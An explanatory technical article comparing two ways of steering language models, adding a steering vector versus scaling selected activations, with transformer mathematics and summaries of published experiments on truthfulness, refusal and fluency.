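# Scaling individual activations or adding a steering vector: two ways to change what a language model does

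## The parts of a language model that can be steered

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. To calculate these probabilities, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which vary with the text. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every text.

Steering changes a model's output by editing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Prompting changes the input text, and fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three methods in this way and lists reversibility as one of steering's strengths, since the user can weaken an edit or switch it off without retraining the model. Researchers have used steering to shift a model's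 tone, factual accuracy and safety. Steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting, according to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026).

The best-known kind of steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a whole activation vector. Another kind multiplies only a few chosen individual activations by a factor. Comparing the two requires knowing which activations a model has and how each reaches the output.

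### One token through one layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different weights. LLaMA2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because many steering experiments use its chat version. It has 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Cancedda, 2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*).

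When the model processes the last token of the prompt "Rome is in", it first looks up the embedding of "in", a list of 4,096 numbers. This embedding is the token's first hidden state, the vector that carries the token's information from layer to layer. Every token has its own hidden state. The hidden state is also commonly called the residual stream because, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains, it is a running sum to which each layer adds its results. Layers pass information to each other only through this sum.

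A layer makes its additions in two steps. Write $h$ for the hidden state that enters the layer. Then

$$h^{\text{mid}} = h + \sum_{k=1}^{32} \text{head}_k, \qquad h^{\text{next}} = h^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(h^{\text{mid}})).$$

First, each of the 32 attention heads computes an update from normalised hidden states, and the model adds all 32 updates to $h$. Then the feed-forward block (FFN) computes one more update from the result, which the model also adds to $h$. The updated $h$ is the input to the next layer.

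Normalisation comes before both steps. LLaMA2 uses a version called RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides every coordinate of a vector by the vector's root mean square and then multiplies it by a learned constant, the gain $g_i$:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\text{RMS}(a)}\, g_i, \qquad \text{RMS}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}.$$

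Normalization first rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{n}$ (64 for 4,096 coordinates), whatever its original length. The gains then stretch some coordinates and shrink others by amounts that do not depend on the text.

RMSNorm affects steering, as a vector with two coordinates shows. It turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into roughly (0.85, 1.13), so doubling a whole hidden state does not change what the next heads receive. Doubling only the first coordinate of (3, 4) gives (6, 4), which RMSNorm turns into about (1.18, 0.78). The second coordinate was not edited, but its normalised value falls from 1.13 to 0.78. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, the side effect of editing one is usually tiny, but it grows with the size of that coordinate. The model normalises only a copy, so the hidden state in the running sum keeps its length. Doubling it therefore still has an effect, because the updates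 that later layers add are half as large relative to it.

### Heads and neurons

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token so far, including the current one, the head computes a value vector of 128 numbers from that token's normalised hidden state. It also computes a weight for each token, which depends on how well something in the current token's hidden state matches something in the other's. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. If a head at the token "in" gives "Rome" a weight of 0.8 and splits the rest between "is" and "in", its output comes mostly from the value vector for "Rome". A weight matrix then expands the output from 128 numbers to 4,096 so that the model can add it to the hidden state.

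Programmers usually describe the last step differently, saying that the model joins the 32 outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions give the same answer, so one can edit each head's contribution without changing the others. The joined outputs have 32 × 128 = 4,096 coordinates, as many as the hidden state, but coordinate 84 of a head's output doesn't specifically correspond to coordinate 84 of the hidden state. The matrix generally spreads a change in one head coordinate over all 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state.

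The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It expands the normalised hidden state to 11,008 numbers, passes them through a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result to 4,096 again. The numbers in the middle, after the nonlinearity, are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block's output as a sum over them:

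$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{u} n_u\, w_u .$$

Here $n_u$ is the value of neuron $u$ for the current token and $w_u$ is a fixed list of 4,096 weights. The neuron's value therefore sets how much of $w_u$ is added to the hidden state. Multiplying $n_u$ by 1.5 makes the neuron's contribution 50% larger without changing its direction. A method can also change the block's output, a list of 4,096 numbers, just before the model adds it to the hidden state.

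| Where | Numbers per token, one layer | Numbers per token, all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Attention head outputs | 32 heads × 128 = 4,096 | 131,072 (1,024 heads) |
| Neurons | 11,008 | 352,256 |

### From the last hidden state to a word

After the last layer, the hidden state of "in" is its embedding plus every update along the way, an identity that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states for transformers of this type. For LLaMA2-7B that makes 33 updates in each of 32 layers, or 1,056 in all. The model normalises this final vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is 32,000 scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

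$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$. Only differences between logits count. If an edit raises the logit of "Italy" by 1 relative to that of "France", the odds of "Italy" against "France" go up by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

One can read the effect of an edit directly from this sum only at the very end of the model. An edit in layer 15 changes the input of the 17 layers after it, so they compute different updates. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note for researchers, attributes this to the nonlinearity in the feed-forward block, to normalisation, and to attention, which also draws on the other tokens. On this view, additive edits often work in experiments, but the architecture does not guarantee that they will.

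Some newer models also depart from the single running sum used in LLaMA2-7B. The technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe models with several parallel residual streams per token (four in Motif 3), which are mixed between layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability tools assume one stream and do not carry over directly. Steering methods would have the same problem, since someone has to choose which stream to edit.

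### Contrastive pairs

Most methods use contrastive pairs to find which activations bear on a behaviour such as truthfulness. These are matched examples, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that does not. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang; answer A is yes and answer B is no. To study whether a model accepts correction, the experimenter runs it on the question followed by "A", then on the question followed by "B", and records the activations at the answer letter both times. All the text before the letter is identical, so it cannot account for any difference between the activations.

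The experimenter then subtracts the second record from the first and averages over $N$ pairs:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_j^{\text{pos}} - a_j^{\text{neg}}\right).$$

A single pair is not enough, because its difference also includes whatever distinguishes the letter A from the letter B. Averaging over many questions cancels that part, but only if the wanted answer is sometimes A and sometimes B.

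One can add the average $d$ to an activation as a steering vector, or use it only to rank heads or coordinates and pick out those that differ most. In either case, a large difference shows only that an activation varies with the behaviour. One can learn whether the activation helps produce the behaviour by editing it and looking at the output.

Some pairs match less closely than these. *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2024) pairs a question and its correct answer with the same question and a randomly chosen wrong answer, which may differ in many words. To remove a concept such as "church", *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compares 700 texts that involve the concept with 700 that involve other concepts, without pairing them. With looser matching, more of the difference can come from things other than the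 behaviour.

### What "neuron" means

Papers on steering use the word "neuron" for different things. SADI, a method from Wang and colleagues, multiplies selected activations by a factor, and its neurons are feed-forward units after the nonlinearity, as above. GAPS adds a vector to selected coordinates only, and uses "neuron" for any coordinate of the hidden state. A layer of LLaMA2-7B would have 11,008 neurons in the first sense and 4,096 in the second, with no overlap between the two sets.

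In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "atomic unit" for a column of a weight matrix, because they note that "neuron" is traditionally associated with the rows. When a matrix multiplies an activation vector, each coordinate of the vector sets how much of one column enters the result. Their method, AUSteer, edits single coordinates, which strengthens or weakens the corresponding columns.

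Even in the feed-forward sense, a neuron's value can be taken at two different points. LLaMA2's feed-forward block multiplies the output of its nonlinear function by a second set of 11,008 numbers before it shrinks the result. SADI takes the neuron's value from the nonlinear function, while *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) takes it after the multiplication, just before the shrinking step. The choice doesn't matter if a method multiplies a given neuron by a factor, because the product changes by the same factor either way. It does matter if a method adds to the value, because anything added before the multiplication is rescaled by the second number.

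Below, "neuron" means a feed-forward unit after the nonlinearity, and "coordinate" means one number in any activation vector, such as a hidden state or a head's output. In these terms, GAPS edits coordinates of the hidden state.

### Two separate choices

Anyone designing a steering method has to choose which operation to use and how many elements to edit. These are separate choices, as two formulas show. Let $h$ now stand for any activation vector, and let $m$ be a mask, a list of zeros and ones with a one for each coordinate that the method edits. The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

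$$\text{Adding:}\quad h' = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v) \qquad\qquad \text{Multiplying:}\quad h' = h + \delta\,(m \odot h)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\delta$ set the steering strength. The first formula adds a multiple of a vector $v$ that the experimenter prepared beforehand, while the second scales selected coordinates of the activation itself. For example, with $\delta = 0.5$, a selected coordinate of 2 becomes 3 and one of −2 becomes −3.

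Both adding and multiplying can use a mask to select which coordinates to change. Adding with a mask of all ones is whole-vector steering, and multiplying with a mask of mostly zeros is element-wise scaling. Papers most often compare these two combinations, but the other two also exist. GAPS adds with a mask that leaves out many coordinates. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) multiply each entire activation vector by a single factor. They treat granularity, the size of the smallest unit that a method edits separately, as a choice that depends on the use.

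Much of the literature changes the operation and the part of the model being edited at the same time. SADI multiplies a limited number of elements, and Wang and colleagues compare it with a method that adds a vector to the whole hidden state. If SADI scores higher, the cause could be the multiplication, the selection of elements, or the place in the layer where the edit happens. To separate these, an experimenter has to change only the operation or only the selection.

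## Whole-vector steering: adding one direction to an activation

With a mask of all ones, the formula for adding becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

Here $h$ is usually the hidden state of one token at one layer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on contrastive pairs and subtract the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it, at a chosen layer. This gives the steering vector $v$, which researchers call the difference of means.
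2. Multiply $v$ by a strength $\alpha$. A negative strength steers away from the behaviour.
3. Add the product to the hidden state at the chosen layer while the model processes new text, and let the later layers run as usual.

Suppose hidden states had only three coordinates, and the two averages were (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2). Then $v$ is (1, 0, −2). With a strength of 2, steering turns the hidden state (3, −1, 1) into (5, −1, −3). The middle coordinate doesn't change because the two averages are equal there. When hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, the averages are almost never exactly equal in any of them, so steering changes nearly every coordinate, most of them slightly.

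Computing and adding a steering vector does not require training the model. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. The experimenter still has to find a good layer and strength, usually by trying several on held-out examples.

### ActAdd, CAA and ITI

Three methods from 2023 established this kind of steering. Their original results come from models far weaker than today's and are now mostly of historical interest, but later papers still use the methods as baselines.

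Activation Addition (ActAdd) builds a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, subtract one prompt's hidden states from the other's at each position, scale the differences, and add them to the hidden states of the user's prompt. They tested a wedding vector on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. When they added the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of the steered texts contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

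Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, averages over many multiple-choice pairs and adds the result to the hidden state of every token after the user's prompt. On questions about accepting correction, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the accepting answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The method did not work equally well for every behavior. Adding a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. In the 7B model, a vector taken from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information.

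Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. For each of its 1,024 heads they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's 128 numbers. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many did no better than chance. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output $z_k$ of each to

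$$z_k' = z_k + \alpha\,\sigma_k\,\theta_k .$$

The direction $\theta_k$ is again a difference of means, pointing from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. The factor $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, so the same strength $\alpha$ can be used for heads whose outputs vary by different amounts. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the score on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining to answer.

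ITI edits the outputs of fewer than 5% of the attention heads, but these outputs spread over the whole hidden state, and the numbers it adds are the same for every text. Li and colleagues point out that the method therefore amounts to adding one constant vector per layer, which can be stored permanently in the model's weights.

Li and colleagues also ran a comparison that varied only which activations they shifted. The unsteered model scored 30.5%, shifting all heads gave 35.4%, and shifting 48 whole heads gave 42.3%. They then shifted the same number of single coordinates, chosen from anywhere in the model for their large weights in a probe trained on all heads together, which gave 39.2%. The single coordinates produced more truthful answers than the whole heads (55.3% against 45.1%) but damaged the model's language more. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary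 text, rose from 2.16 to 4.01, compared with 2.41 for whole heads. The way they chose the coordinates may partly explain why these scored lower overall than whole heads, since a large probe weight shows only that a coordinate helps to detect truthfulness.

### How the added vector reaches the output

A vector added at one layer stays in the running sum, so every later attention head and feed-forward block receives it in its input. The vector could change how much weight an attention head gives each earlier token, or it could leave those weights the same and change what the head copies from each token.

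Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, separated these for one behaviour, refusal, in which a model declines a request. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and added the vector at one layer to every token of the prompt and the answer. For each new token, they first ran the model without steering and stored all its attention weights. They then ran it with steering, using the stored weights at every layer so that the vector could not affect them. They did the same with the value vectors, which the heads copy. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the input of the value vectors or of the feed-forward blocks.

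| What Cheng and colleagues blocked | Average loss of steering success, in percentage points | Range over models and tests |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| All changes to value vectors | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| Direct contribution to value vectors | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| Direct contribution to feed-forward blocks | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

Without any blocking, steering succeeded on 80% to 100% of the test prompts. Keeping the heads' old weights reduced this success rate only slightly, but making the heads copy the old values removed most of it.

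The arithmetic of attention makes this less surprising. Let $a_j$ be the weight that a head gives to token $j$, and $W$ the matrix that turns a normalised hidden state into the head's contribution to the running sum. If every token carries the same added vector, the direct change in that contribution is

$$\sum_j a_j\,\frac{\alpha}{\text{RMS}(h_j + \alpha v)}\,(g \odot v)\,W .$$

Everything before $(g \odot v)W$ is a single number, so the direction of the shift is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. The weights $a_j$ can only change its size a little. Cheng and colleagues call the fixed part, $(g \odot v)W$, the steering value vector. They multiplied it by the model's final vocabulary matrix to see which tokens it promotes, and for one head in Gemma the results included "prohibition" and "forbidding". In some cases, the same test on the steering vector itself gave only unrelated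 fragments.

The steering vector also acts through the feed-forward blocks. Removing it from their inputs weakened steering almost as much as removing it from the inputs to the attention value vectors. Cheng and colleagues did not study what the feed-forward blocks do with the vector, so the route through attention values is better understood.

A vector added somewhere else can take another route. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query, which it computes from the current token, with a key from each token so far. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied vectors that researchers add to the query. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query $q$ changes the score of token $j$ to

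$$\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $k_j$ is the token's key and $d$ the number of coordinates in the query. As with logits, only differences between scores count, so the vector has an effect only if it favours some tokens over others. In this case shifted attention is the whole mechanism. It also causes much of the capability cost. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention, and steering often drew weight away from them. When Luo and colleagues suppressed the shifts in general, most of the steering effect disappeared as well. When they blocked only the shifts from the important tokens to the rest, steering kept over 95% of its effect and the loss on unrelated tasks fell by a factor of five to seven.

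### Most of the vector's coordinates are dispensable

Cheng and colleagues also tested how many coordinates of the vector are necessary. They scored each coordinate by how strongly a small increase in it moved the model towards the steered answer, and set the low-scoring ones to zero. Most of the effect remained with about 85% of the coordinates at zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In one test on Llama, nine of the 3,072 coordinates were enough to keep the success rate within about 5% of its original value.

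A steering vector can keep most of its effect after many of its coordinates are set to zero. Zeroing the numerically smallest coordinates left most of the effect in place up to about 80%, and zeroing coordinates at random did so up to about 40%. The tolerance for random removal suggests that many coordinates carry overlapping parts of the same signal. Far more coordinates could be removed when they were chosen using a gradient calculation on steered runs of the model, so a small subset can produce most of the effect. Computing the difference of means alone doesn't require that extra calculation.

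Cheng and colleagues compared the difference of means with two trained vectors. The three pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet the important coordinates left after zeroing overlapped more than chance would explain, and the sets of internal connections that transmitted the vectors' effects overlapped by about 90%. These results cover one behaviour and one layer per model, so other behaviours may need more coordinates.

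Cheng and colleagues kept the addition and changed only the number of coordinates, so a sparse edit can work without any multiplication.

### The costs of a fixed shift

Whole-vector steering adds the same $\alpha v$ whether or not the model was already going to behave as intended. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation of CAA and points out that the behaviour after steering depends partly on how much of it was there before, so a given strength has no standard meaning. If $v$ has length 1 and two hidden states have components of 1 and 5 along it, steering with a strength of 4 raises those components to 5 and 9. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B and found a related problem, that the same direction worked on one input and failed on another. A gate can leave some inputs unsteered, but the inputs that are steered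 may still all receive the same shift.

Adding a vector also changes the length of the activation:

$$\|h'\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\alpha\,(h \cdot v) + \alpha^2 \|v\|^2 .$$

A steering vector of length 5, added at right angles to the hidden state, turns a hidden state of length 10 by 27 degrees and stretches it to 11.2. It turns one of length 20 by only 14 degrees and stretches it to 20.6. Hidden states generally grow longer from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, say this is why the strength is hard to tune, because a value that suits one layer can be far too large or too small at another.

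High steering strengths damage the text, a problem that appeared in all three early papers. Panickssery and colleagues restricted CAA to modest multipliers because larger ones lowered the quality of the answers. At those multipliers, the damage was small. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Li and colleagues found that the TruthfulQA score first rose and then fell as they increased the strength, because the model increasingly answered "I have no comment". Turner and colleagues used ActAdd to reduce a toxicity score for the model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

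### Rotating the activation instead

Several researchers have attributed the loss of fluency to the change in the activation's length and proposed rotating the activation towards the steering vector, which preserves its length. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) is an early method of this kind. It reflects an unwanted activation across a boundary between the two kinds of example and then adjusts the angle, because a full rotation matrix for thousands of coordinates would take a lot of computation.

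Rotation combines adding with multiplying. Let $\hat v$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, $c$ the cosine of its angle with $h$ before the edit, and $\gamma$ the cosine wanted afterwards. Then

$$h' = k\,h + \|h\|\,(\gamma - kc)\,\hat v, \qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^2}{1-c^2}} .$$

The method multiplies all coordinates by the same factor $k$ and adds a multiple of $\hat v$ that depends on the activation. This also partly solves the fixed-shift problem, because the method changes an activation less if it already points the right way.

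Vu and Nguyen rotate the hidden state within a fixed plane that contains the steering direction, so the user sets an angle instead of a strength. They argue that RMSNorm removes the hidden state's length before any block uses it, leaving only its direction to steer. They tested the method on refusal and emotion in models with 3 to 14 billion weights and report that general language performance declined little.

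Angular Steering moves every activation to the same angle in a plane, whereas *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) turns every activation by the same amount, which keeps the differences between inputs. Dang and Ngo also object that the usual code for Angular Steering does not preserve an activation's length, but the formula they give for that code does preserve it, because it replaces the part of the activation that lies in the plane with a part of equal length. In eight models, their method never exceeded their limit for perplexity, a measure of fluency that rises as text becomes less predictable, while Angular Steering often did, especially in small models. But their method also edits fewer layers, which alone could explain the better fluency.

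A similar doubt applies to *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026), which rotates the activation along the shortest path towards the difference-of-means direction. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), a gate allows the rotation only if the activation lies close enough to the opposite direction. *Spherical Steering* reports a gain of 10% over addition-based methods on TruthfulQA and two tests of everyday reasoning, without a loss in the quality of free text. The gain could come from the rotation or from the gate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) ran the same gated rotation and found the gate mostly closed for sentiment in two models. It did not include a run without the gate, so its results can't separate the two effects either.

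*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) provides better evidence for rotation. It steers models to resist harmful prompts and compares its rotation with a matched addition. Rotation protected the models more often, and both methods left the activations of harmless prompts largely unchanged.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests most directly whether length matters. It covers seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction of a hidden state recognised these concepts about as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. This supports the reasoning behind rotation.

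The steering results were less favourable to rotation. Aparin and Gaintseva chose the strength of the addition separately for each token so that both edits left the activation at exactly the same angle and differed only in the length they gave it. At large angles, rotation raised perplexity far more than addition did and lost more accuracy on MMLU. If the activation starts at right angles to the steering vector and ends at $\gamma = 0.7$, rotation shrinks everything else in the activation to 71% of its size. Addition leaves the rest at full size and increases the total length by 40%. Normalisation removes the difference in length from the next block's input, but later updates are larger relative to the shorter hidden state. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that a fixed length leaves too little room for the rest of the context, though they did not test this directly.

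When Aparin and Gaintseva gave all tokens the same shift, as CAA does, restoring the hidden states' original length afterwards made little difference. They conclude that fluency also depends on how evenly the change in angle is spread across tokens. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) justifies restoring the length of hidden states by showing that lengths at a given layer hardly vary between inputs in four models. Aparin and Gaintseva, however, found fairly stable lengths in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen, but much more variation in Gemma.

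They also tried a compromise, rotating the activation and then multiplying all of it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. At $\gamma = 0.7$, a factor of 1.2 made perplexity about 1.8 times lower than with pure rotation and changed the scores for the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Since 1.2 was the largest factor they tried, the best value may be higher.

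## What multiplying does that adding does not

The factor of 1.2 in that experiment applied to the whole activation. Element-wise scaling multiplies only the coordinates that a mask $m$ selects, so the two methods under comparison are

$$\text{whole-vector steering:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{element-wise scaling:}\quad h' = h + \delta\,(m \odot h).$$

Scaling also adds a vector, $\delta\,(m \odot h)$, but this vector is computed from the activation $h$, so it differs from text to text.

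### A worked example

Adding the vector (1, 1, 1, 0) to the activation (2, −1, 0, 0.5) gives (3, 0, 1, 0.5). Multiplying the activation's first three coordinates by 1.5 ($\delta = 0.5$) gives (3, −1.5, 0, 0.5). Both edits raise the first coordinate to 3, but adding raises the second while multiplying lowers it, and only adding changes the third. Now suppose another text produces the activation (0.2, 1, 0, 3).

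| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, −1, 0, 0.5) | (0.2, 1, 0, 3) |
| After adding | (3, 0, 1, 0.5) | (1.2, 2, 1, 3) |
| Shift from adding | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| After scaling | (3, −1.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.5, 0, 3) |
| Shift from scaling | (1, −0.5, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.5, 0, 0) |

Adding a steering vector shifts both texts' activations by the same amount, which makes the second text's small first coordinate six times as large. Scaling shifts each coordinate in proportion to its value, so the shift in the first coordinate is a tenth as large for the second text as for the first, and the shift in the second coordinate has the opposite sign.

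A constant vector can match the effect of scaling only on average. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for edits to a model's weights, which also shift an activation by an amount that varies with the text. The constant vector with the smallest mean squared error is the average shift over a sample of texts. For one scaled coordinate, that average is $\delta$ times the coordinate's mean, and the mean squared error is $\delta^2$ times its variance. The second coordinate in the example averages zero over the two texts, so the best constant shift for it is zero. But if a coordinate always lies between 9 and 11, scaling it by 1.5 adds between 4.5 and 5.5, and adding a constant 5 does almost the same.

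The proportional shift seems to help a little in practice. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed shift in AUSteer, average accuracy on reasoning and maths questions fell from 83.96% to 82.05%. Part of that drop may come from their choice of fixed shift, which was the mean difference between contrastive examples and not the average of the proportional shift.

### Zeros, signs and the choice of zero

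Scaling leaves a zero at zero, so it cannot switch on something absent. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, point out the same limit for an edit that strengthens an activation's component along a direction $d$ of length 1:

$$h' = h + a\,(d \cdot h)\,d .$$

Multiplying an activation's component along $d$ changes nothing if that component is zero. Scaling one coordinate is the special case in which $d$ points along that coordinate's axis. Glass and colleagues used this method to make five models answer more briefly, reducing average answer length from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. Their test prompts already asked for a very brief answer, so the direction was probably active before the edit. It is unclear whether amplification would also shorten answers to prompts without such a request.

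Adding has no such limit, which is why ActAdd's wedding vector could bring weddings into texts that would otherwise hardly ever mention them. Its drawback is the fixed shift described earlier. Scaling is also imprecise, because a factor above 1 changes a coordinate most where it is already largest, which may be where the text needs the least change.

Multiplying a coordinate by a positive factor also keeps its sign. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the coordinate, a factor of 0 removes it, and a negative factor reverses its sign. SADI, the scaling method of Wang and colleagues, uses a positive $\delta$, so it moves every selected coordinate further from zero. If the wanted behaviour is associated with higher values, this moves negative coordinates in the wrong direction, which is a problem for the rule that selects the coordinates.

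The effect of scaling depends on where zero lies. Temperature works the same way: warming a room by 10 degrees Celsius means the same wherever the scale starts, but doubling its temperature does not. A steering vector is a difference between activations, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that moving the origin leaves such a difference unchanged, because the move cancels in the subtraction. For scaling, nothing cancels. Scaling around a reference point $c$ instead of zero gives

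$$h' = c + (1+\delta)(h - c) = (1+\delta)\,h - \delta c ,$$

which differs from ordinary scaling by the constant $-\delta c$. For the coordinate between 9 and 11, scaling around 10 by a factor of 1.5 gives values between 8.5 and 11.5, which only spreads them out. Ordinary scaling by the same factor gives values between 13.5 and 16.5, which mostly raises them.

Zero may be the wrong reference point for hidden states. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, typical activations are often far from the origin, and the usual level of most behaviours is not "none". The same problem arises in ablation, the practice of disabling a component to see what it does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that setting a component to zero can push a model far outside its usual range of activations, and that replacing the component with its average over many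 texts keeps the model closer to that range. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the most common value instead of zero or the average, because activations often cluster around a single peak.

Zero has a clearer meaning for neurons and head outputs, because either one adds nothing to the hidden state when it is zero. LLaMA2's nonlinear function also returns values near zero for strongly negative inputs, so a neuron at zero is close to "off". In small image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. That result is old and may not carry over to language models, whose later layers may rely on a component's average contribution.

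### What normalisation cancels

RMSNorm cancels a positive factor $c$ on a whole hidden state, as Zhang and Sennrich showed, but the running sum keeps it. If $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the updates that later blocks add, the final hidden state is

$$c\,h + u_1 + u_2 + \dots = c\left(h + \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots}{c}\right),$$

and the last normalisation removes the $c$ outside the bracket. Multiplying the hidden state by $c$ is therefore the same as dividing every later update by $c$.

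The factor of 1.2 must therefore have lowered perplexity for Aparin and Gaintseva by reducing the weight of all later updates to 1/1.2, or about 83%, because it could not change the next block's input. Such reweighting can even steer a model. Stoehr and colleagues trained one factor for the hidden state at each layer and token position of GPT-2 XL, and these factors could switch the model's preference between two names. Each factor can only rescale or reverse a vector, so the switch must come from the changed weight of later updates, perhaps with some reversals.

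Scaling only some coordinates does change the direction. Let $\rho$ be the selected coordinates' share of the hidden state's squared length, and $k = 1 + \delta$ the factor. The hidden state turns by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{\sqrt{1 + (k^2-1)\rho}} .$$

With a factor of 1.5, the angle is 2.8 degrees if the selected coordinates hold 1% of the squared length, and 11.5 degrees if they hold 40%. The second figure is the most that this factor can achieve. Beyond 40% the angle shrinks again, and at 100% it is zero. In general the largest possible angle for a factor above 1 satisfies

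$$\sin\theta_{\max} = \frac{k-1}{k+1},$$

so doubling can turn a hidden state by at most 19.5 degrees, and no positive factor reaches 90. Adding a vector can turn an activation by any angle below 180 degrees, a limit that Vu and Nguyen mention. Edits in several layers can add up to more, but a single scaling edit with a moderate factor is a gentle one.

The formula for $\theta$ does not include the length of the hidden state. Scaling an activation by a given factor therefore turns long and short hidden states by the same angle if $\rho$ is the same, whereas adding a fixed vector turns long ones less. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the general rule that RMSNorm discards the part of a small change that points along the hidden state and divides the rest by the state's root mean square. The change made by scaling grows in proportion to the hidden state, and the division cancels that growth. This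 removes one reason why steering strength is hard to transfer between layers, though $\rho$ may still differ between them.

Normalisation also spreads the effect of scaling to coordinates outside the mask. It multiplies each of them by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (k^2-1)\rho}} .$$

Multiplying selected coordinates by 1.5 before RMSNorm shrinks the normalised values of the other coordinates. They shrink by 0.6% if the selected coordinates initially hold 1% of the squared length, and by 22% if they hold half. A single very large coordinate can hold that much. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) describes this effect in video generation models, where amplifying one such coordinate weakened the updates at that token and erasing it strengthened them. The same arithmetic applies to any model that uses RMSNorm.

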